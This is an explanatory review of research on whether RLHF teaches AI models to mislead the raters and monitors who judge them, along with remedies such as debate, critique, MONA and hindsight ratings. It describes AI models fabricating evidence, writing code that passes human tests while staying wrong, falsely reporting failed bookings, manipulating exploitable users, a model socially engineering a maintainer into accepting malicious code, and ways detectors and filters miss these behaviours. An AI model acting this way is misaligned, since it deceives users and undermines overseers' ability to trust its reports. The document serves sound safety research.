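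Linch, writing for the research organization Forethought, weighs the laboratory results against the scarcity of real-world effects. Linch's best guess is that current AI is somewhere between the median human and the median professional across all kinds of persuasion. But Linch also describes AI doing well outside the laboratory, when researchers in Zurich covertly posted AI-written arguments on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to change it. The AI accounts ranked at about the 98th percentile of users at changing minds. When OpenAI had contractors rate similar arguments from the same model, GPT-4o, they placed it at only about the 78th percentile.

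Unlike the audiences of the political campaigns, people on ChangeMyView have chosen to read the arguments. The case therefore fits the theory that attention is what limits persuasion. It also suggests that ratings can understate a text's effect, although the two percentiles measure different things. Chen and colleagues note that judgments of a message's persuasiveness rarely match its measured effect. If a developer asks raters to flag answers that seem too persuasive, the raters may miss many that are.

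A model already has its overseers' attention because the developer pays them for it. A rater can't ignore an answer the way a voter can ignore a text message, and a monitor has to read the record to do the job. Influencing raters also requires reaching far fewer people than influencing an electorate, since a small workforce can supply the comparisons that shape a model used by millions. Hackenburg and colleagues include people who audit AI systems among those whose judgments a misaligned system might try to influence.

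*What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a related case from the institute's own testing. During a cybersecurity challenge, a model used social engineering to try to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. Maintainers have to review what people submit, so the model did not have to attract an audience first. AISI cautions that such examples do not show how effective this kind of influence is.

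Applying the 21-point effect to raters would still be a mistake. Participants in Kalla's experiment gave opinions on a policy, whereas a rater judging facts may have a source to consult and a bonus for getting the answer right. The model being rated also usually has no instruction to change anyone's mind. Sceptics can add that persuasion fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again five to ten months later, most of the effect had gone. Fading limits lasting influence, but it happens too late to affect a verdict that a rater gives minutes after reading.

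### Checkable tasks and AI feedback

Some training has no human judge to influence. When a developer trains a model on mathematics problems with known solutions, a program can check the final answer and give a reward of one or zero. A confident tone or a well-chosen quotation makes no difference to the score. Developers can score programming tasks in a similar way, by running the code against a set of tests.

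The Chinese company DeepSeek described this division of labor in January 2025, when it published its reasoning model R1. In the last stage of training, DeepSeek used fixed rules to check answers in mathematics, programming and logic. For more general requests, it used reward models meant to capture human preferences. AI comparisons cost far less than human ones, which pushes other developers in the same direction. Developers seldom publish how much of their training relies on each kind of feedback, so it is hard to tell how much influence raters still have.

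When a program checks the output and sets the reward, the model has no incentive to influence a rater, but only for the part the program checks. A coding agent may pass every test and then write the user a summary of its work. The tests don't check whether the summary is honest about shortcuts, and they may miss the shortcuts too. Someone has to look for those problems, so some of the work moves from raters to monitors.

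With AI feedback, an AI judge makes each comparison instead of a person, but the judge has often learned from people. If it exactly reproduces raters' preference for a confident tone, it has the same effect on the trained model as the raters would have had, though it applies the preference more cheaply and more often. The reward models that Shapira and colleagues tested show that automated judges can have this kind of flaw.

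A developer can try to avoid the problem by giving an AI judge written principles in place of human ratings. Such a judge can also read a whole passage that a rater would have to skim. But the judge may itself have been trained with RLHF, and the developer still needs a way to check its verdicts. The obvious test is to compare them with human verdicts. If people are wrong on 20% of yes-or-no items, a perfect judge would agree with them only 80% of the time, so a developer who chose the judge with the highest agreement would prefer one that copied all their mistakes and agreed every time.

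## The case that better procedures can protect the judge

Researchers who think an unaided rater is too easy to mislead have proposed two kinds of remedy. Some procedures help the rater judge well, and others change the training so that the model is no longer rewarded for misleading the rater.

Suppose a traveler asks an AI assistant to book a hotel room. The assistant fills in the forms and the payment page times out, but the assistant reports that the room is booked. A rater has three minutes to score the report. A log records everything the assistant did on the hotel's website, but it is 3,000 lines long.

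### Debate and critique

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes that two AI models argue in front of a human judge. Both models see the question and state their answers, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and the judge decides which model gave the most true and useful information. The debate is zero-sum, so each model gains by exposing the other's mistakes. The judge's decisions supply the reward for training. After training, the developer can ask a model for its answer without running a debate.

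In the hotel case, the defender of the report says the traveler has a room. The challenger says the traveler doesn't, because the hotel never issued a confirmation number. The defender cites the number LX-4471 on line 2,210 of the log as the confirmation number. The challenger replies that LX-4471 is only a search reference, which the website issued before the payment page opened. The dispute now depends on that one line, so the judge opens it, sees the words "search reference," and rules for the challenger without reading the other 2,999 lines.

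Any other lie the defender told would also have to fit the rest of the log, and the challenger would need to find only one place where it didn't. Irving and colleagues' central claim is that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie. If that is true, honesty is the best strategy and training should push both models towards it. They say only experiments can show whether the claim holds in a particular setting.

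A debate can be short because it follows a single line of argument, while the complete case for an answer would branch at every step into several possible replies. If skilled debaters choose the line, the result is also evidence about the branches they left out, since a debater with a better argument would have used it. Irving and colleagues compare this to an amateur watching two professionals play Go. The amateur can't evaluate the moves but can count the final score, and the winner is probably the better player.

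Their example of counting prime numbers shows how much work this can save. Suppose a model states how many primes there are below a million. The judge can't count them, so the model also states how many lie in each half of the range. If the total is wrong, at least one of those counts must be wrong, and the opponent says which. They keep splitting the disputed half until, after 20 splits, a single number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime.

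Irving and colleagues proved a general version of this. If two models debate with perfect play, a judge who can do only quick computations can settle any problem in the class PSPACE, which contains the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. When a single model answers unopposed, the same judge can settle only problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to check. The researchers call these results analogies, because human judges aren't algorithms and trained models don't play perfectly.

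Critique is a simpler procedure than debate. A second model lists the flaws in the first model's answer, and the first model doesn't reply. In the hotel case, the critic might write that the log contains no confirmation number. Critique takes less of the rater's time than a debate, and it works well when a flaw is easy to confirm once pointed out. But the critic can be wrong. If the log does contain a confirmation number, on line 2,950, a hurried rater may trust the critic and reject an honest report. A critic that learns from raters' approval also has its own incentive to be persuasive. Irving and colleagues note that a claimed flaw can itself be flawed, which someone then has to point out. If the replies continue, the procedure becomes a debate.

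### Preparing the judge

A rater who reads the assistant's report that "your room is booked" before opening the log will probably look for signs that it is. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) describes this tendency as anchoring, in which people adjust later judgments toward the first information they receive. One remedy is for the rater to search the log for a booking and record a verdict before reading the report. If the rater then changes the verdict, they have to name the fact that led them to change it.

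The first verdict also lets the developer measure how the model's answers affect raters. Suppose raters change 100 yes-or-no verdicts after reading the answers, and the developer has an answer key. If 80 of the changes were corrections, the answers mostly helped the raters. If only 40 were, the answers misled them more often than they helped. Without the first verdicts, the developer can't tell whether the model persuaded a rater or the rater would have reached the same conclusion alone.

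Judging first takes extra time, and it requires a question that the rater can attempt without help. Someone who can't read a log, for example, can't form a useful first verdict. Judging first therefore helps least on the difficult items where developers most need protection.

Developers could also train raters to recognize manipulation. Liu and colleagues built debates around four techniques that such training might cover: anchoring, needless length, logical fallacies and professional-sounding jargon. If an assistant used jargon to report a booking, such as "the reservation object now persists in the property's inventory system," a trained rater would ask for the confirmation number.

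However, a course can cover only the tricks its teachers know about, and RLHF may reward others that nobody has named. A course can also make raters suspicious of everything. Suppose half of all answers are right, and a course cuts the share of wrong answers that raters accept from 30% to 20% and the share of right answers they accept from 60% to 40%. Two-thirds of the accepted answers are right both before and after the course, so the raters have become stricter without getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

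EU law includes a weak version of this remedy. Article 14 of the AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk AI systems to enable the people overseeing those systems to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely automatically or too heavily on a system's output. It does not specify how. The article applies to systems in use, so it could cover some monitors but would not normally cover the raters who help train a model.

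The requirement does not apply yet. The Act set starting dates in August 2026 and August 2027, but an amending regulation postponed them. The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The requirement will now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices.

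### Removing the reward for influence

Other procedures try to keep an assistant from benefiting when it influences the rater, which could help even when the rater doesn't notice the influence. How well they work depends on whether the assistant misleads people in one step or first makes them easier to mislead.

Suppose the assistant can turn off the traveler's email alerts before it reports on the booking, and the traveler rates the report the next day. If the alerts are on, the traveler notices that no confirmation has arrived and punishes a false report, but if they are off, the traveler suspects nothing. An overseer also gives the assistant 1 point for leaving alone a setting that nobody asked it to change.

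| What the assistant does | First step | Second step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves alerts on, admits the failure | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Leaves alerts on, reports a booking | 1 | −5 | −4 |
| Turns alerts off, admits the failure | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Turns alerts off, reports a booking | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Training that maximizes the total reward teaches the assistant to turn off the alerts and lie. The simplest remedy is to shorten the training horizon, which is how far into the future rewards still count toward an action's credit. If training credits each action only with the reward from its own step, the assistant loses a point by turning off the alerts and gains nothing. It therefore leaves them on, and an honest report then earns more reward than a false one.

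The drawback is that useful preparation also goes unrewarded. An assistant that checks early that the traveler's card is valid would get no credit when the payment succeeds. Carroll and colleagues add that a short horizon can hide the harm that influence does. Clickbait gets clicks but later erodes the user's trust, so a system rewarded only for the next click has no incentive to stop showing it. They note that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

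Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tried to keep the short horizon without giving up on planning. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval." An overseer, or a model standing in for one, looks at each step and estimates how much it will help later on. Training then chooses the action with the highest sum of two rewards:

$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_{a}\,\big[\,r^{I}(s,a) + r^{A}(s,a)\,\big]$$

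Here $s$ is the current situation, $a$ is a possible action, $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning would instead add the rewards that later result from the action. With MONA, checking the card earns credit as soon as the assistant does it, because the overseer can see why it will help. Turning off the alerts earns credit only if the overseer believes that it will help.

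The overseer has to decide whether to approve a step without seeing how it turned out. Otherwise the high rating for the false report would also reward the step that made it possible. Farquhar and colleagues found that multi-step cheating returned when they let approval depend on outcomes.

MONA does not remove the incentive to mislead the overseer about a single step. For example, the assistant might say turning off the alerts will reduce clutter. And if the traveler rated the report immediately, before noticing the missing email, the false report would earn 10 points under MONA whether the alerts were on or off. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't fix sycophancy in individual replies and that developers need to combine it with other methods.

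They also expect MONA to make some systems less capable, because a model won't learn a good plan that its overseer fails to recognize as good. Their example is Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol. It looked like a blunder to top players and turned out to be brilliant. In January 2025 they advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, because they thought developers could still detect and correct most cheating by other means.

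Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, took nearly the opposite approach and asked for ratings after raters had seen the consequences. Raters who score the booking report immediately have to predict whether the traveler will have a room, and the report itself influences that prediction. They don't need to make it if they score the report after learning that the traveler arrived and found no reservation.

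Waiting for real consequences would be slow and could hurt people, so Liang and colleagues simulate them. A language model predicts what the user would do next and what would happen, and the rater sees this before giving a score. In one example, a shopping assistant falsely tells a customer that two products have the 8K resolution the customer wants. The claim can earn a high score if the rating comes right after the conversation, but a rater who first sees a simulated purchase knows that the product lacks the feature.

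The simulator must not rely on the assistant's claims to establish the facts. If it started from the assistant's booking report, it would assume the traveler had a room, whether or not one was booked. Liang and colleagues therefore exclude the conversation from the information the simulator uses to work out the facts. The simulator may still make mistakes, but the assistant can't cause them by exaggerating.

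Hindsight helps less when the consequences include changing the rater. The traveler without a room will be angry, but Bob, who is converted to conspiracy theories in Carroll and colleagues' example, would still approve of what the system had shown him.

Farquhar and colleagues object that rewarding outcomes brings back the incentive to prepare several steps ahead. An assistant trained on hindsight ratings gains by turning off the alerts if doing so can hide the failure from the rater. They would rather use foresight and deal with one-step deception separately. The choice between the methods depends partly on whether the AI can tamper with the evidence about outcomes. Tampering may be difficult for an AI that recommends products, but an agent with access to someone's email could do it easily.

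### Arguments too long to check

Debate exposed the false booking because the challenger could find the line that disproved it. But a dishonest debater might break an easy question into many subclaims, some so hard that neither side can find the mistake even if both know there is one. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. Debaters produced such arguments without prompting in early experiments on debate.

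Length alone may not be a serious problem. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculated how much of a debate the judge has to read. One debater writes down the result of every step in a computation, and the other points to a step that doesn't follow. The judge reads the location of that step, its claimed result and its two inputs. For a computation with $m$ simple logical steps, the judge reads at most $\log_2 m + 3$ bits, or about 23 bits for a million steps. But the proof assumes both debaters have unlimited computing power, so the challenger can always find the bad step, whereas an obfuscated argument works by making that step impossible to find.

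In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed debates that an honest side can win with a realistic amount of computation. But debaters must write out the whole argument in a form that people can check. A coding model, for example, would have to document why every part of its program works. This requirement removes much of the efficiency of following a single line of argument.

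*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes which model has to find the flaw. A model called the prover breaks its claim into subclaims, and a model called the estimator gives each one a probability. To win, the prover has to show that one of these probabilities is too high or too low. If the argument is so tangled that neither model can find the mistake, the estimator can assign low probabilities and the prover can't show that they are too low, so the obscurity counts against the prover.

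The method also rejects some correct arguments. Suppose the prover argues that a booking succeeded because 20 independent steps all succeeded. If each step had a 99% chance of success, the chance that all of them succeeded is about 82%. If the estimator puts each step at 95% instead, that chance drops to 36%, and the prover may be unable to show that 95% is wrong. Small disagreements matter less when the argument rests on three independent records, any one of which would prove the booking. If each record has an 80% chance of being sound, the chance that at least one is sound is 99.2%, and at 75% it is still 98.4%.

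The theorem guarantees that an honest prover can win, but only when the prover can find a sturdy argument. The protection against false arguments doesn't depend on this condition. An early version of the paper defined the condition incorrectly, which led to an error in the main theorem. A version from July 2026 corrects the error.

### Errors that all judges share

Pointing out a flaw helps only if the judge recognizes it. Irving and colleagues worry about belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion fits one's existing beliefs. One remedy they suggest is a majority vote of several judges. If each judge is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right about 78% of the time. If they all make the same errors, the vote is no better than one judge. If their errors are independent but each is right only 40% of the time, voting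 lowers accuracy to about 35%.

Liu and colleagues found in an experiment with 369 judges that rhetorical tricks shifted verdicts toward the side using them by an average of 8.6 percentage points. A supporter of debate can reply that the opponent can point out a trick and that developers can instruct judges to punish it. Irving and colleagues also suggest giving more weight to people who judge well and avoiding questions on which people judge badly. The opponent's warning works only if the judge accepts it, and the other remedies require developers to know where human judgment fails.

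Irving and Amanda Askell addressed this in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019). They argued that AI developers would have to study people as well as models, and they described debate as an amplifier. It could help a judge who gives up mistaken beliefs when someone exposes them to reach answers they would never have found alone, but a judge who welcomes anything that confirms a prejudice would train the debaters to supply more of it. Debate might therefore improve the verdicts of judges above some threshold of ability and worsen those of judges below it, though Irving and Askell called this only an intuition. They proposed testing judges in experiments where people played the AI debaters, so that the research wouldn't have to wait for better models.

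A debate can have a lasting influence on the judge even when the verdict is right. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) points out that many different true arguments can win the same debate, so a debater can choose among them for some other purpose. Using only true statements, the challenger in the hotel debate could expose the false booking and also mention several real cases in which reading the log was a waste of time. The judge would get this booking right but might check fewer logs next month.

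In Holland and colleagues' mathematical model, a debater can slant its statements so slightly that it does not lose the debate, yet reveal more about an unrelated matter with every round. They propose checking for discrepancies that persist across rounds, which limits the slant but does not remove it.

### Building a safety case on debate

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to show before relying on this approach. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. The paper considers an AI agent that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage that research, for example by inventing results.

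Their argument has four parts. The developer must show that training has made the agent good at debate, and that an agent that is good at debate gives correct answers nearly all the time. The agent must also stay that way in use. They hope to ensure this by continuing to run debates about its answers and actions and retraining it on the verdicts. The remaining errors must be tolerable, so the agent would run in an isolated data center that the developer resets after each job.

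The second part depends on the judges. Random errors should average out, so Buhl and colleagues would look for systematic ones by holding trial debates on questions with known answers. They acknowledge that good judgment in mathematics may not carry over to subjects where nobody can check the answers. They also exclude questions that involve value judgments, and suggest letting debaters block the kinds of claims that people tend to misjudge.

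The first part also has a gap, because an agent might avoid using certain good arguments in training so that training doesn't reinforce them. Buhl and colleagues don't know how to rule this out reliably. They concluded in 2025 that nobody could yet make a strong safety argument from their sketch, but they were hopeful that better techniques would change that.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes research on alignment safety cases for mostly presenting them as justifications for systems that already exist. In established safety-critical industries, engineers use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. By that standard, a developer would find out how its judges make mistakes before training a model on their verdicts.

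## Does training on human approval teach models to mislead evaluators?

In most early experiments on misleading models, researchers produced the behavior on purpose, for example by telling a model to deceive people or by giving it a reward that invited cheating. Such experiments may show little about normal training, so Wen and colleagues used rewards they considered standard and had people judge a model's answers before and after RLHF. People accepted many more wrong answers after the training. A later review of the code found faults in the training that change what this result means but don't invalidate it.

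### The experiment with paid evaluators

The researchers chose two tasks with answer keys. In the reading task, the model received a long passage and a question about it with two possible answers, then chose one and wrote an argument for it. The wrong answer was the most tempting one available, judged by the votes people cast when building the dataset. In the programming task, the model wrote a Python program to solve a problem. Each problem had 34 tests on average, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all of them.

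They started from two models with about 7 billion parameters each, Llama 2 for reading and DeepSeek-Coder for programming, and first trained them to imitate existing good answers. For the RLHF stage of the reading task, they tried two reward models. The general one learned from 38,716 comparisons by users of Chatbot Arena, a public website where people pick the better of two models' replies. The task-specific one learned from 8,525 human ratings of arguments about such passages, from an earlier study of debate.

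No large set of human ratings existed for the programming task, so the researchers ran a pilot to see how people check programs. People mostly wrote a few simple tests, 2.4 per program on average. The researchers therefore gave a program full reward if it passed the two easiest official tests. This reward correlated with people's verdicts at 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between two people's verdicts (0.63). True correctness correlated with people's verdicts at only 0.49.

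For the reading task, Wen and colleagues hired 45 people through the freelancing site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They kept 35 after a trial round, dropping people with very low accuracy, especially those who agreed with whatever the model argued. For the programming task, they hired 20 students, mainly of computer science and electronic engineering, and kept 10. This screening probably left evaluators who were harder to fool than average.

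Readers had three minutes per answer. Programmers had ten, and could write tests and run the program in that time. No evaluator judged the same question twice or knew whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF. The evaluators judged both versions of each model on 250 questions per task, which took about 150 hours.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | False approval rate, before and after |
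|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' true accuracy barely improved, so in all three cases a developer who tracked only approval would have seen progress where there was almost none. With the task-specific reward model, readers choosing between two answers were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than guessing at random. The false approval rates cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed can't explain the rise.

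Wen and colleagues checked two other explanations. The first was that a few gullible evaluators had driven the averages, but error rates rose for 71% or 76% of the readers, depending on the reward model, and for 90% of the programmers. The study had only ten programmers, and their result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049), while the readers provided much stronger evidence (p = 0.003). The second explanation was that evaluators had tried less hard on the later answers, but readers used their full three minutes on both sets of answers, and programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds against 540).

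### How the trained models misled people

The reading model already invented evidence before RLHF, but the evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. It also sometimes defended one answer for several sentences and then switched to the other, which evaluators noticed. After RLHF, its arguments were more consistent and its reasoning errors were harder to spot. In one case, it made up statistics about the economics of academic publishing, and the evaluator cited them as the reason for agreeing.

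The programming model learned to write wrong programs that passed the kinds of tests people write. Before RLHF, its wrong programs typically failed the evaluator's first test. Afterwards, they could pass all three to five of the evaluator's tests, although the model had never seen those tests in training. The programs also had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, which made them harder to read, so evaluators had to rely on testing. For one problem, the program written before RLHF passed 58.3% of the official tests, and its mistake was easy to find because the code was clearly laid out. The program written after RLHF passed only 26.8% of the official tests, but it passed every test the evaluator tried.

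The researchers also tried to detect the wrong programs with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. The same method had worked almost perfectly on a model other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code when a trigger was present. On the RLHF model, it did little better than guessing. A detector that works on models deliberately trained to deceive may therefore miss models that became misleading as a side effect of training.

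As a control, Wen and colleagues repeated the training with a reward for actual correctness and had people judge the results on 160 of the questions. Accuracy improved, while approval rose only slightly or fell. The false approval rate rose much less than it had with the ordinary rewards. On the reading task, the model's explanations were often unconvincing, and many evaluators marked themselves as unsure. The smaller rise in false approval suggests that the earlier increase came from what the reward measured rather than from the training method itself.

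### Faults in the training setup

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the reading experiment did not resemble normal RLHF. They had planned to build on the experiment, and Carroll also led the work on Bob and the conspiracy theories. All three accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but they doubt that this experiment shows how often ordinary training with paid raters produces the behavior.

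Researchers who reran the original code found that the trained model chose the same letter, either A or B, for about 98% of its answers. The published starting model was already lopsided, choosing B 88.5% of the time. They traced the problem to a setting that cut each story to its first few hundred tokens, less than a tenth of the average length. When they gave GPT-4o the full and shortened stories, it judged that the shortened version lacked enough information to settle about 86–88% of the questions.

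The input had to be shortened somewhat because Llama 2 can take in only 4,096 tokens, but the code limited it to about 12% of that. A model that can't find the answer in the shortened text can only guess, and training can at most teach it to make its guess sound well supported.

The reward model had even less information. It received the question, the two options and the model's argument, but none of the story. It could learn what a convincing argument looks like, but it could not check whether the Belphins were robots or distinguish a real quotation from an invented one.

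Chandna and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they write that the original paper mentions none of this. An appendix to that paper lists what each model received during training, and the reward model's list omits the story. But the list for the model that wrote the answers omits it too, even though that model did get a shortened story, so a careful reader could easily have taken the first omission for shorthand.

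They then reran one of the three settings, the reading task with the general reward model, after making three main changes. They replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, gave the full story to both the model and the reward model, and had the model reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original setup it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

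To find out which change mattered, they kept the new model and prompting but removed the full stories again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement depended on having the full stories. But they no longer saw reward hacking, which they defined as training reward going up while accuracy goes down. They take this as a sign that the original result was fragile.

This definition of reward hacking excludes a model that becomes more convincing while its accuracy stays at 50%, because its accuracy hasn't fallen. Wen and colleagues' main finding was similar, since approval rose and accuracy barely changed. Only new human judgments could show whether the model trained without the stories had become more misleading, and Chandna and colleagues did not collect any.

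They acknowledge the other limits. They didn't rerun the task-specific reward model, though it had the same weakness. They also never separated the effect of the new model from that of the new prompting, because each run took eight high-end processors about three days and they could do only one run at a time.

The critics looked at the programming task only briefly. The training code cut short roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited each program to 384 tokens. The token limit might have rewarded dense code, which could explain why the later programs were harder to read. But most descriptions were intact, and the critics would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect on programming.

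Wen replied that both features were realistic. Popular training software often shortens texts, and the leading labs may have enough computing power to avoid this, but many other companies may not. The story was deliberately withheld from the reward model to represent people who have no time to check a long text. Wen also cited earlier debate studies whose judges could not read the full story either. Chandna and colleagues answer that the judges in those studies had other information to help them decide whether an argument was true. Wen conceded that people could disagree about where unintended deception begins but stood by the original claim.

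### What the experiment still shows

The faults were in the training, and the human judgments are still valid measurements. The evaluators could read the whole story, which the reward model could not access, and they still accepted far more wrong answers after RLHF. Arguments that scored well with the reward model also persuaded people who could check them against the story. This was not guaranteed, because tricks that score well with a reward model often look absurd to a person.

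The experiment no longer supports the broader claim that standard RLHF makes models misleading. In the reading task, the reward could favor true answers over false ones only by luck, and the model could rarely find the true answer. Under those conditions, RLHF taught the model to be convincing. The control supports this interpretation, since a reward that favored true answers produced much less misleading behavior.

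How much this matters in practice depends on how often real judges can check what they approve. Suppose a judge can check some answers and always judges those correctly. The judge approves the rest 50% of the time when the argument is plain and 70% of the time when it is convincing, whether or not the answer is true. A model that raises its accuracy from 50% to 72%, as in the rerun, gains 22 points of approval on the answers the judge can check and nothing on the others. A model that becomes more convincing gains 20 points on the answers the judge can't check.

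If the judge can check 90% of answers, accuracy is worth about 20 points overall and convincingness 2. If the judge can check only 10%, those values are about 2 and 18. A model can become more accurate and more convincing at the same time, so better checking reduces the reward for misleading people but doesn't remove it.

The original reading experiment was close to one end of this range and the rerun was close to the other. In the rerun, the reward model received the full story every time, whereas a person with three minutes to read 5,000 tokens can't take in the whole story. A rater is probably somewhere in between, depending on the task. Raters can check a short factual answer quickly, but they might have to rely on the model's own account of much of a day's work by a coding agent.

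On some questions, raters may not have a firm view for training to reward. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that people often answer survey questions without holding an opinion, or form one on the spot from whatever cues are available. In two sets of RLHF ratings, they found that raters' inconsistencies leaned systematically in particular directions. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. They did not test whether a model's wording supplied the cues. But if people form some of their opinions while rating, they could easily take cues from the answer in front of them.

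*Machine Bullshit* (2025) measured four kinds of misleading language before and after RLHF: empty rhetoric, vague hedging, unverified claims and paltering, which means using true statements to give a false impression. After training, more than 80% of the model's answers earned the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase, and all four kinds became much more common in a marketplace test. This supports the idea that satisfaction and misleading language can rise together. However, the counts are a weaker sign of harm than Wen and colleagues' false approval rates, because they describe only the text, and a reader might not be fooled by an empty phrase.

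### Training on simulated users

The worst mistake evaluators could make in Wen and colleagues' study was to approve a wrong answer. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what a model might learn when approval comes from users with something at stake. Testing this on real people would have been expensive and, in some scenarios, unethical, so they had language models play the users.

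They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model that already had safety training, and repeatedly trained it on conversations that the simulated users had marked with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. They built four kinds of scenario:

| Scenario | What earned good feedback | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Supporting a harmful desire, such as using drugs | To encourage it and leave out the dangers |
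| Booking help | Not mentioning that a booking had failed | To report a false success or discourage the booking |
| Advice on a risky first step, such as trying smoking | The user taking the step and enjoying it | To play down the risks so that more users took it |
| Political questions | Agreeing with the user | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The model behaved almost entirely well at the start, except in some of the advice scenarios. The harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds of training and grew more extreme. We asked earlier whether training would find behavior that a model rarely shows. Here, ordinary random sampling was enough to find it, even though the behavior often went against the model's safety training. Williams and colleagues saw the same pattern in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

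In exploratory runs, the researchers trained models on rewards up to ten steps ahead, and harmful behavior did not increase much compared with one or two steps. They attribute this to unstable training and expect longer planning to increase harmful behavior once training methods improve. For now, the result does not support the idea that models learn to change a person over a long conversation to earn later rewards.

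In the first experiments, every user rewarded bad behavior. This is unrealistic for the therapy scenario, since many people would presumably give better ratings to a chatbot that talked them out of taking drugs. The researchers therefore made most users reward good advice and only a small group reward encouragement to take drugs. The users' background descriptions included hints about which group they were in, portraying some as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and others as independent.

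Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, the model learned to recognize them and encouraged harmful behavior mostly in conversations with them. It gave the other 98% appropriate advice. The model could also identify exploitable users when their descriptions didn't call them gullible but differed from other users' descriptions in some other way. In a random sample of 50 conversations, a developer would expect to find one with an exploitable user and would have about a 36% chance of finding none.

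Public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity also often did not reveal the change, because the trained models scored about the same as before. When only 2% of the therapy users were exploitable, there was no difference in scores.

Williams and colleagues then tried two remedies. First, they mixed ordinary safety examples into each round of training, at up to 75% of the data. This barely reduced the harmful behavior in the therapy scenario but improved the benchmark scores, so the model appeared to have become safer than it had.

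The second remedy used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to filter out harmful conversations before training. The researchers tried several versions, including one with written principles and one that scored harm on a five-point scale. Filtering often helped, but no version worked well in every scenario. In the therapy and political scenarios, the filter removed much of the bad behavior from the training data, but the model being trained still learned to behave badly from the borderline conversations that got through.

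In the booking scenario, the filter stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The model instead learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. The filter didn't catch this because the question seemed reasonable, and the user still didn't learn about the error. Users who decide to stay home may never find out that the booking failed, whereas they would have discovered a false confirmation when they arrived.

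The simulations show that a common kind of training can lead a model to exploit a weakness in the people who give feedback, even if very few of them have it, and that the resulting behavior can escape tests and filters. They can't show that real people have these weaknesses, because the researchers wrote them into the simulated users' instructions. The researchers themselves call the feedback rule in the advice scenario unrealistic. The success rates therefore depend on the design of the simulations and do not predict how many real users a chatbot would manipulate.

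The targeting result also applies less to raters than to users, because a model usually knows nothing about the rater who will score its answer. It can learn only tricks that work on raters on average. Williams and colleagues note an exception for raters who hold the conversation themselves, since their messages give the model information about them. The exception also applies to red-teamers in long conversations if developers train on their verdicts.

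### The GPT-4o update

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in spring 2025 shows a related failure with real users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

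The company finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

Before release, the update generally did well in automated tests of the model's behavior, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The company's expert testers, who spend long sessions with each new model, did not name sycophancy as a problem, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style.

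OpenAI later said it had been wrong to put the favorable numbers ahead of its testers' sense that something was off. The user trial was a poor check on this problem because it relied on the same kind of judgment as the new training reward. If users tend to give a thumbs up to flattery, a model trained on their clicks will flatter them more and also do well in a trial that counts their clicks. The expert testers' judgment was more independent, but they had no statistics to support it.

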